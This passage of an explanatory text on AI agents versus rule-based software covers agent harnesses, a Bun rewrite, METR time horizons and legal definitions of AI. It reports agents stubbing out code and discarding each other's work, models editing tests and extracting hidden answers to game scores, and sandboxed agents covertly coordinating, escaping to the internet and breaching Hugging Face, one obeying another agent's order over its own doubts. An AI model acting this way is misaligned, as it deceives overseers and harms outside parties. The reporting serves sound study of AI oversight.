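A workflow might ask a model to write an advertisement, check its length, and then ask the model to translate it into French. The model supplies the words, but the program always makes the same requests in the same order. Another workflow might have a model sort customers' messages into refund requests and technical problems, then handle each kind with a different set of instructions. Someone who reads the code can list every path a message could take, but can't predict the wording of the replies.

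Anthropic recommends workflows for jobs that divide into known steps, and agents for jobs that take an unpredictable number of steps. Agents usually cost more and take longer, and their errors can build up. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, which is often a single request to a model.

Some systems fall in between. In one design the guide describes, a model divides a job into parts and code passes each part to another model. In an article on TRT World, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects to companies that apply the word "agentic" to anything a computer does, including looking something up on the web. Milind Tambe, who has studied software agents for three decades, recalls that researchers in the 1990s already agreed that there was "not a perfect dividing line".

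### The loop around the model

A language model only turns text into more text. It cannot open a file or run a test. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook for a graduate course, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary program that calls the model and carries out the actions it chooses. A simple harness might look like this:

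```
record = instructions + goal + list of tools   # people write these
repeat at most 200 times:
    reply = language model's output for record  # the model chooses here
    if reply contains no action:
        return reply                            # the agent has stopped
    if the action is on the permitted list:
        result = run(action)
    else:
        result = "not permitted"
    add reply and result to record
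return "stopped after 200 steps"
```

All of these lines except the one that calls the model are rules like those in the savings program. Anyone can work out what the harness will do with a given reply. The call to the model is different because nobody can read the model's parameters as instructions.

The model keeps no memory between replies, so the harness sends it the whole record each time. This lets the result of one action influence the next. People also shape the agent's behaviour through the tools they provide. Anthropic's engineers noticed that a model made mistakes with file locations after moving to a different folder. They changed the tool to require each file's full path, and the mistakes stopped.

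Cao (2026) argues in *Agentic Software* that agents are a new kind of software because the system generates its decision logic while it runs, whereas older software has the decisions written in its code. An agent may write code, run it once and throw it away. Cao works for an investment company and makes larger claims, including that the change was inevitable. But the distinction fits the loop above, because the harness is permanent and contains almost no decisions about the task.

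The user gives the model a goal as text, with no score attached. How the model responds depends on its training, and the habits it learned from training on other objectives can conflict with the user's goal.

### One failing test, repaired two ways

In an invented example, a shop has a program that adds up its orders. A test runs the program on a file of 2,000 orders and compares the total with the correct one. One morning the test fails. The shop's programmer has written a script for such failures:

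1. Run the test.
2. If it passes, report success and stop.
3. If the error message says that a software package is missing, install the package and go to line 1.
4. For any other error, report failure and stop.

This time, the error is that the program cannot read "12,50" as a number. The programmer did not foresee this error, so the script reaches line 4 and stops. It has not fixed the error, but it has done no damage, and the programmer knows exactly what it did.

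An agent with the goal of making the test pass might proceed as follows:

1. It runs the test and receives the same message.
2. It opens the file and finds a price with a comma where the others have a decimal point. It corrects that price.
3. It runs the test again. The same error appears 40 lines further down, so it drops the plan of correcting prices one by one.
4. It searches the file and finds 140 prices with commas. It writes a helper script that changes every comma to a point, and runs it.
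5. It runs the test. The program can now read every price, but the total is £1,248.75 too low.
6. It compares the old and new files and finds that "1,250" has become 1.25. It restores the file and changes the helper script to delete any comma that has three digits after it.
7. It runs the test, which passes, and reports what it changed.

The helper script is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, but the model wrote it. The programmer could add a line about commas to her own script, which would then handle this error every time, faster and more cheaply than an agent. The script would still stop at the next error she had not foreseen.

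The agent decided its course one step at a time. The first version of the helper script produced a wrong total, and the second version depended on that total. Afterwards, the programmer can read the record and see every action, but she could not have predicted those actions from any document that existed that morning.

A second run on the same file might go differently. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model is 70% likely to open the file of orders after the first error and 30% likely to open the program instead. The chance that two runs make the same choice is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If every run involved five choices like this, two runs would agree on all of them only about 7% of the time. An early difference also changes the record, which changes the probabilities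 for everything that follows. Developers can set the software to always take the most likely token, but runs may still differ if a file has changed or a website is slow.

In one run, the agent might correct the file, and in another it might change the program to accept commas. Both would be reasonable repairs. In a third, it might replace the correct total in the test with whatever the program currently prints, so the test would pass even though the shop's accounts would be wrong.

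### Porting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers have to specify when to free each piece of memory. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these mistakes because its compiler rejects the faulty code.

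*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. At the busiest point, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude were working at once. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Claude's public price, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Before the agents began rewriting Bun, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and the model wrote the conclusions into a guide. A second document set out when the program should free each piece of memory. Sumner read both, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. The main work ran in about 50 loops, which Claude wrote and edited at his request. In a typical loop, one copy of the model wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.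 The reviewers saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them. The port thus combined both of Anthropic's designs, because code fixed the order of writing and review, and the models chose how to do each part.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the loops' output. Two minutes into the first full run, agents that shared a copy of the code began issuing commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he had the loop forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but could not have worked. He gave the reviewers a stricter rule, and the behaviour stopped within hours. Some of Bun's tests used so much memory and disk space that written instructions were not enough, so he had the operating system enforce limits, though the machine still crashed several times.

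When all the pieces were first put together, the compiler found about 16,000 errors. The agents worked through these and then through Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version only after every test passed on all six types of computer. He also checked that the tests were really running.

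The tests missed some faults that the translation introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones and says the team has fixed them all. One came from a statement inside an internal check. In Zig, the statement ran in every version of Bun, but the Rust compiler removed the check, including the statement, from the version for users. As a result, a feature worked for the developers and failed for everyone else. The Rust version also fixes 128 bugs. In a trial that packaged the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes.

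Sumner has an interest in the result because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, he works there, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released. Willison (2026) checked part of his account by searching his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found signs that it already contained the Rust version, as Sumner had said. The comparison with three engineers is only an estimate, although The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* notes that rewrites planned for nine months can take more than two years. Bun was also an unusually suitable project, because few jobs come with such a complete specification. The old program showed what the new one should do in every situation, and its tests did not depend on the language it was written in.

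### Time horizons

METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, reports results as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. An agent with a four-hour horizon might spend only ten minutes on a four-hour task, whether it succeeds or fails.

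According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and, using its usual method, estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a range of 5 to 40 hours. The ranges are wide because the test has few long tasks. An estimate longer than a day's work also extends the trend beyond most of what METR measured.

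A 50% success rate is a low standard for most work. The tasks that a model completes 80% of the time are much shorter than those it completes half the time, because success falls gradually as tasks get longer. For example, if a model has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and halving the length of the task doubles its odds, it has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

| Length of task for a person | Odds of success | Success rate |
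|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |

This invented model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Someone who needs it to succeed 99% of the time could rely on it only for tasks of up to about two and a half minutes.

A user can accept a less reliable agent if she can easily check its work. If a good test can recognise a correct program, a 50% success rate may be enough, because three independent attempts would include at least one success 87.5% of the time and the test would show which one to keep. An agent that sends payments needs a higher success rate because it can't discard a wrong payment and try again.

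### Twenty steps at 98%

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail often on a long task. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and a single mistake ruins the result, the agent has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of succeeding at a 20-step task and a 13% chance of succeeding at a 100-step task.

The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. In the shop example, the first version of the helper script turned £1,250 into £1.25, and the agent repaired it two steps later because the total was wrong. If an agent corrects half its mistakes, only 1% of steps cause lasting harm, and if it corrects nine in ten, only 0.2% do.

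| Share of mistakes corrected | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Half | 82% | 37% |
| Nine in ten | 96% | 82% |

Over 100 steps, an agent that learns to correct nine in ten of its mistakes raises its success rate from 13% to 82%, the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes at each step. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, lists the ability to recover from errors among the things that make agents powerful. Recovery depends on feedback, however. The wrong total revealed the mistake in the helper script, but nothing would have revealed a wrong price in a file that no test covered.

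Steps in real tasks are also not independent, since one mistake can cause others. Cao reports results from EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents make a long series of changes to the same software. Twelve leading models scored over 80% on separate tasks but at most 38% when each change had to build on the last. The Bun port was long too, but its agents had a fixed target and could compare their work with the old program throughout.

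### Cheating in evaluations

Agents also engage in specification gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models from several developers that obtained impossibly high scores on its programming tasks. For example, they changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing answer that the scorer used for comparison. METR had first tried the tasks on people and agents to make the instructions clear and cheating difficult.

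The models rejected such strategies when METR asked about them and showed that they knew users would not want them, so misunderstanding does not explain this behaviour. Asking for honest work did not always help. MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). For one set of prompts, the rate of cheating was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods the task's designer had probably intended.

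Training is a likely explanation, because it strengthens whatever scores well. MIRI retells a harmless case from OpenAI, in which a scoring model happened to give higher marks to texts that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those marks learned to mention such creatures, and their texts were then used to train newer models. Training can likewise strengthen a habit of writing programs that only appear to work, if an automatic test rewards them.

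By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to undermine the measurements. METR detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but the estimated horizon changes greatly if it counts them as successes or excludes them.

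| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

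Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does what the user meant, while counting it as success measures how well the model can get a scorer to accept its work. The first method may understate what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. METR also warns that how often a model cheats depends partly on the wording of the tasks and prompts.

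OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication, because METR had received confidential information. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could find and use security weaknesses. One was a research model it did not plan to release. In each task, an agent has to retrieve a hidden answer by exploiting a weakness in a given piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to contact one another, and nobody had asked them to attack a real company.

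OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how these limits failed. The sandboxes had access to a shared service for installing software. During training in May, agents began using the service to leave messages for other agents, and later found ways to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled the later security response did not know how far it went. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to agents using the service as a message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

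In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the evaluations. By 8 July, agents had created a new message board. Over the following days, they combined several weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

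METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and focused on 7 to 13 July. According to METR (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack. By sharing their findings, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. Some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others.

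One of the other agents called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. A second paused, writing that the instructions did not cover an outside company and that it should not do unauthorised harm. When a third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second went ahead as if someone with authority had approved. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

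### Why the agents attacked

METR's investigators found that the agents' attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic scorer worked, as part of a wider effort to fool it or tamper with it. The Decoder, summarising OpenAI's first disclosure, had earlier reported a different motive, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the tests.

OpenAI's report explains why the agents would have kept going after most of them had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. Some had read the published description of ExploitGym, which says that its scorer also checks whether an agent used the intended weakness. Messages on the board warned that the right answer might therefore not be enough. Agents went on attacking Hugging Face for days because of this check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include it, so nothing they did there could have raised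 their scores.

The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and those that did the most reasoning drove most of the activity.

OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary cause, whereas METR traces the attack itself to the work on the scorer. Both may be right about different stages. Both explanations also rely heavily on the reasoning the models wrote before acting, and Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 shows that a model's text can differ from what it computes. The evidence is stronger for the attack because investigators could compare the reasoning with thousands of messages and with what the agents then did. "Motive"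 here means the aim that best fits the text and the actions, and it can be identified without deciding whether a model wants things.

### A wrong rule and an unauthorised step

Robodebt caused harm by applying a wrong rule as written, and lawyers had questioned that rule before the system started. At OpenAI, an agent attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. Its instructions described a legitimate test, and someone who read all of the harness beforehand would have found no mention of the company.

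The incident came from the same ability that let an agent repair the shop's file. A fixed script stops at an error its author did not foresee, whereas an agent looks for a way past it. A misplaced comma and a block on internet access are both obstacles to an agent's goal, but the block is deliberate. Some of the agents recognised the difference, writing that the attack was probably outside their instructions, but went ahead anyway.

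OpenAI compares the cheating with the CoastRunners boat, which could do no harm outside its game. An agent can affect whatever its harness and sandbox let it reach, and the agents in July could reach far more than OpenAI believed.

The fault is also harder to correct than Robodebt's, because OpenAI has no single rule to remove. The behaviour came from the models' parameters, the pressure of the tasks and gaps in the surrounding software. OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had reinforced this kind of cheating, which became more frequent during the run.

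### OpenAI's response and what remains in dispute

OpenAI locked away the research model's parameters and paused part of its training work. It has been moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It now requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they must pause the work. The company is also changing its training rewards so that a model can score well by reporting that a task is broken or by stopping safely.

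OpenAI argues that safeguards it already had would have prevented much of the damage. The evaluation ran without the instructions and checks used in its public products, and when OpenAI added them in later tests, attempts to break into other systems became over 100 times less frequent. The company also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. Its staff used that knowledge to improve the monitors for the investigation, so their success with this incident is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one.

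Much of the argument since then has been about how serious a warning the breach was. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued unintended aims) as of security. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, since a system that tries very hard to complete a task may find that communicating, hiding information or influencing the scorer helps. If that is right, the remedy is mostly to set tasks and enforce limits better. But clearer tasks would not be enough if the agents had begun to pursue access and information for the group's sake, as OpenAI says some did.

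METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind and investigate the causes of the worst ones. It says it has documented dozens more across all the major developers. It had already found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. According to METR, an outside test before release cannot distinguish real improvement from concealment, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

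## How legislators and courts have drawn the line

Legislators and judges sometimes have to decide, for different reasons, whether a system only follows rules that people wrote. EU legislators wanted to regulate artificial intelligence without regulating every spreadsheet. Judges in Singapore had to work out who knew what when two programs made a contract, and judges in Britain had to decide whether a company could patent a trained neural network. Each drew the line in a different place, and a new EU law on defective products doesn't draw one.

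### The EU's definition of an AI system

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Act's rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets the definition in Article 3(1).

Most useful programs meet most parts of the definition. It says that an AI system runs on a machine, works with some independence, has an explicit or implicit objective, and produces outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the world outside it. The system "may" also adapt after its release, but it doesn't have to. Even the savings program, which counts the weeks a person needs to save for something, works with some independence, because it calculates the answer without further help once someone enters a price. But it probably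 doesn't meet the remaining requirement, that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

According to Recital 12, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". But the same recital lists both machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as techniques that allow a system to infer. In the latter, people encode what they know and the system draws conclusions from it.

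MYCIN, the medical program with rules written by specialists, seems to fit both the exclusion and the second kind of technique. Data Protection Report, a legal blog, points out this contradiction in the recital. One way to resolve it is to distinguish rules about what to do from rules about what is true, though the recital does not do so. Robodebt's rules specified what the computer should do with each person's income. MYCIN's rules described infections, and the program worked out which rules to use and in what order.

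### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, dated 29 July 2025, are meant to make the definition easier to apply. Paragraph 39 lists expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques, and gives early medical diagnosis programs as a prominent example. Paragraph 55 mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" but doesn't explain how to tell these from expert systems that count as AI.

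The guidelines also describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition, even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Systems that speed up or improve established methods of mathematical optimisation. Some of these use machine learning, for example to approximate the behaviour of clouds in a weather model.
- Basic data processing, such as finding every customer who bought a product last month or calculating the average of a survey.
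- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough solution when an exact one is impractical.
- Simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature as the forecast for tomorrow.

Paragraph 48's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that uses minimax, which chooses moves by assuming that the opponent will always make the best reply. Minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 counts search methods as AI.

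The Commission's general reason for excluding these systems is their limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It adds that heuristic programs apply predefined rules instead of learning from data, and may adapt and generalise less well than systems that learn. But expert systems also apply predefined rules without learning from data, so the second reason would exclude MYCIN along with the chess program.

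If the test is whether a program learns from data, two programs with similar search methods can be classified differently. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used minimax but learned its own weights, so it would probably count as AI. By that test, the chess program Stockfish would have become an AI system in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, although people still wrote the search.

The first group could also exclude some neural networks, because it covers trained models that approximate functions in optimisation problems while maintaining performance. A literal reading might include the network that researchers trained to reproduce the aircraft collision-avoidance table, since an optimisation method had produced that table.

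The Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025, and critics responded quickly. Data Protection Report found no obvious logic behind the examples and said the Commission seemed to exclude basic rules and include complex ones, whoever had written them. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), a statement from an Irish civil liberties group, objected to two of the reasons for excluding systems. The guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and they exclude some machine-learning systems because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. ICCL called the first reason bizarre and said a method's age should be irrelevant. Both passages are still in the July version.

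ICCL's most practical objection concerns logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several weighted factors into a probability. The guidelines name it among the established optimisation methods. Lenders and insurers use it to assess people, and an authority could use it to decide who is eligible for benefits, a use of AI the Act treats as high-risk. ICCL argues that the exclusion covers only attempts to make calculations more efficient, and that logistic regression used to help decide people's cases therefore remains within the definition.

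Data Protection Report suggests that the Act may exclude older methods because it aims at new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. This would explain much of the list, but the exclusion leaves a gap. A program like Robodebt would probably fall outside the definition, because it would only divide, compare and subtract according to fixed rules. It could demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who owed nothing without breaking the Act's rules for AI systems, while a trained model that made fewer mistakes would have to comply with them. People would have to challenge the simpler program under other laws, as Australians did.

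The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also rejects applying the definition mechanically and wants people to assess each system on its own characteristics. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it promised to update the guidelines in light of practical experience and new questions.

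### Whether a satnav is an AI system

A lawyer arguing that a satellite navigator is an AI system could begin with paragraph 39, since the navigator finds its route by searching and nobody wrote that route. Its map of roads and junctions is, in the recital's words, a "symbolic representation" of the task. It has an explicit objective, the shortest travel time, and its output is a recommendation that affects where a car goes.

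An opposing lawyer could reply that people wrote every step of the search, and that paragraph 46 excludes systems that follow "predefined, explicit instructions". Dijkstra's algorithm is also an established optimisation method from 1956, and paragraph 42 treats long use as a sign that a system is not AI. If a chess program that searches by a fixed method is not AI, a navigator that does the same should not be either.

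The comparison with chess is imperfect because paragraph 48 describes heuristics as a way to find approximate solutions, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm finds a route that is provably the fastest on the figures it receives. Still, it would be odd to classify a program as AI because its answers are exact.

Adding trained models to a system strengthens the case for classifying it as AI but does not quite settle it. Google Maps uses a neural network to predict travel times, which is arguably similar to a satellite communications system that the guidelines exclude, where trained models predict network traffic and help to allocate bandwidth. The road weights that Google learned from drivers' trips are harder to exclude on the same grounds, because the exclusion is for adjustments that improve computational performance, and those weights change which route a driver gets.

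Either side could therefore defend its view on whether a basic satnav counts as AI, while a modern map service is more likely to count. The classification may make little practical difference for most navigation systems, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

### A price of 10 bitcoin

In April 2017, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the dispute that followed depended on what its programmer had been thinking. The program belonged to B2C2, an English company that traded on an exchange run by Quoine in Singapore. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed it almost entirely himself. It normally calculated its prices from other traders' orders, but Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether (another cryptocurrency) to use when there were too few orders. At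 the time of the trades, the market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the fallback price came into use:

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program, which accounted for about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with orders. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin.
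2. Over the next six days, the remaining orders ran down.
3. B2C2's program no longer had enough orders to work from, so it offered ether at its fallback price.
4. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining orders that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's.

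B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine's terms described a completed order as irreversible, but it cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Both sides' trading software had worked as programmed. Quoine argued that the contracts were still invalid because its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other party knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until afterwards, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time.

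In 2019, the trial judge compared the program with a kitchen blender. The intentions that explain what a blender does are those of the person who adds the ingredients and switches it on. With trading software, they are those of the programmer, who made the relevant decisions earlier.

Four of the five appeal judges agreed, because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. It could not develop its own responses, so explaining its price of 10 bitcoin required finding out why Boonen had chosen that number. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They also took into account anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

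The judges concluded that Boonen had neither known nor intended this. He had mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect the company in very unusual conditions. He had already lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He did not know about the fault at Quoine, and the judges thought he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". They also decided that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the contracts, since the programs had arrived at those prices exactly as their makers intended. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2.

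The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. Any human trader who saw the prices would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 realised it at 6.15 the next morning and sent Quoine a message with the words "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the court should consider what B2C2 would have believed if it had known about the trades as they happened. He would have allowed Quoine to undo them, because nobody had suggested that this would harm anyone else who had since acquired rights in the money.

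The other judges considered such an imagined human observer artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs without knowing beforehand what contracts would result, and neither had asked for a right to review them. These judges' view makes the outcome more certain for people who trade this way, but when nobody is watching the trades, it can also bind someone to a price that no person would have agreed to.

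### Programs without a programmer's reasons

The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said "to have a mind of its own". The appeal judges limited their reasoning to deterministic programs. They thought the existing law was adequate for this case, and that any fundamental redesign might be better left to legislators.

Whether a program is deterministic may not be the best test for future cases. The judges used the word for a program that always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer told it to do. A trained network with fixed parameters and no randomness has the first property but not the second, because no programmer chose its outputs.

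Suppose a network learned from past trades to ask for 10 bitcoin when there are few orders. Its developer could truthfully say he had never thought about that price. If only his reasons counted, it would be hard to show that he had meant to exploit a mistake, and a company might be in a stronger legal position the less its programmers understood the system. Judges could avoid that result by considering what the developers rewarded during training and what they saw in tests. The Court of Appeal's approach partly allows this, because it also counts what the people running a program learn before the program makes a contract.

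### Whether a trained network is a program

British and European patent law excludes "programs for computers" from patents, though only "as such". This gave Emotional Perception AI, a British patent applicant, a reason to argue that its neural network was not a computer program. The network recommends music and other media files that create a similar emotional response. According to Faegre Drinker's *UK Supreme Court Sets New Standard for AI Patentability* (2026), training aligns measurable properties of the files, such as tempo, tone and rhythm, with the emotions people perceive in them. The UK's patent office refused the application because of the exclusion.

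The High Court reversed the refusal and held that the exclusion did not apply, but the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024. Hogan Lovells' *UK Court of Appeal decides artificial neural networks fall within an exclusion* quotes the appeal court's definitions of a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". The judges counted a network's weights as a program because the weights determine how the network processes information. It made no difference whether a person or a computer had produced them.

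In *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), a unanimous decision of 11 February, the UK Supreme Court also treated the network as a program, but for slightly different reasons. The Court of Appeal had described the network as a computer and its weights as the program, whereas the Supreme Court regarded the machine that runs the network as the computer and the whole network as the program. The company had argued that "computer" meant only a conventional digital computer. The judges replied that this definition would tie the law to currently common technology and exclude old analogue machines and future quantum computers.

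In the example with one adjustable number, training found the value 2.988. Nobody typed that number, but "multiply the input by 2.988" is still an instruction a computer can carry out. IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), a summary for patent lawyers, notes that the ruling applies even if a manufacturer builds fixed weights into a physical circuit. The judges saw no reason for the law to distinguish between instructions created by people and those created by computers.

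The company nevertheless won its appeal, because the exclusion covers only programs "as such". For about 20 years, British courts had asked whether an invention made a new technical contribution, not counting anything the law excludes. The UK Supreme Court replaced this test with the European Patent Office's approach, under which a claim avoids the exclusion if it involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The company's claim avoided the exclusion because a network has to run on hardware.

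The judges called this a very low hurdle. The patent office must then set aside any features that do not contribute to the invention's technical character and decide whether what remains is new and inventive. No British official or court had carried out the first of these steps before, so the judges sent the case back to the patent office without deciding whether the company should get its patent.

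The ruling contradicts the title of Manheim's essay *AI Is Not Software*, at least for the purposes of patent law, but not his point that calling AI software gives people the wrong expectations. The judges were interpreting a phrase in a treaty, and a network met their definition because it determines how a machine processes data.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, counts all software as a product, except free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity. It covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original date, 9 December, which a correction changed in May 2026.)

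Under the directive, a manufacturer must compensate anyone harmed by its defective product, even if they cannot show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a car fails to brake and injures someone, the directive applies in the same way whether a programmer wrote the braking rules or training produced them.

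The four sets of rules therefore divide the same systems in different places.

| | Averaging program like Robodebt's | Expert system like MYCIN | Trained network with fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system under the EU's AI Act | Probably not | Probably | Usually |
| Person whose knowledge counts under the Quoine ruling | Programmer | Programmer | Undecided |
| Computer program under UK patent law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
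| Product under the EU directive, if a company sells it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These differences follow from what each law is for. The AI Act has to single out the systems that need special rules. A court deciding whether someone exploited a mistake must examine a person's intentions, which is easiest when a person wrote the rules. Patent judges had to decide what kind of thing an invention is, so its origin did not matter. Compensation for an injury does not depend on who or what worked out the procedure that caused it.

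### Products that go on learning

The directive does treat learning as relevant when it continues after a product is sold. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features". The Commission's original proposal, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), mentioned only learning.

A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after it put the product on the market. This is reasonable for a ladder that its owner has left out in the rain, but the maker of a product that keeps learning after it is sold could use the same defence for almost anything the product learned. The directive therefore removes the defence for defects that come from software, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the software or update is within the manufacturer's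 control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates.

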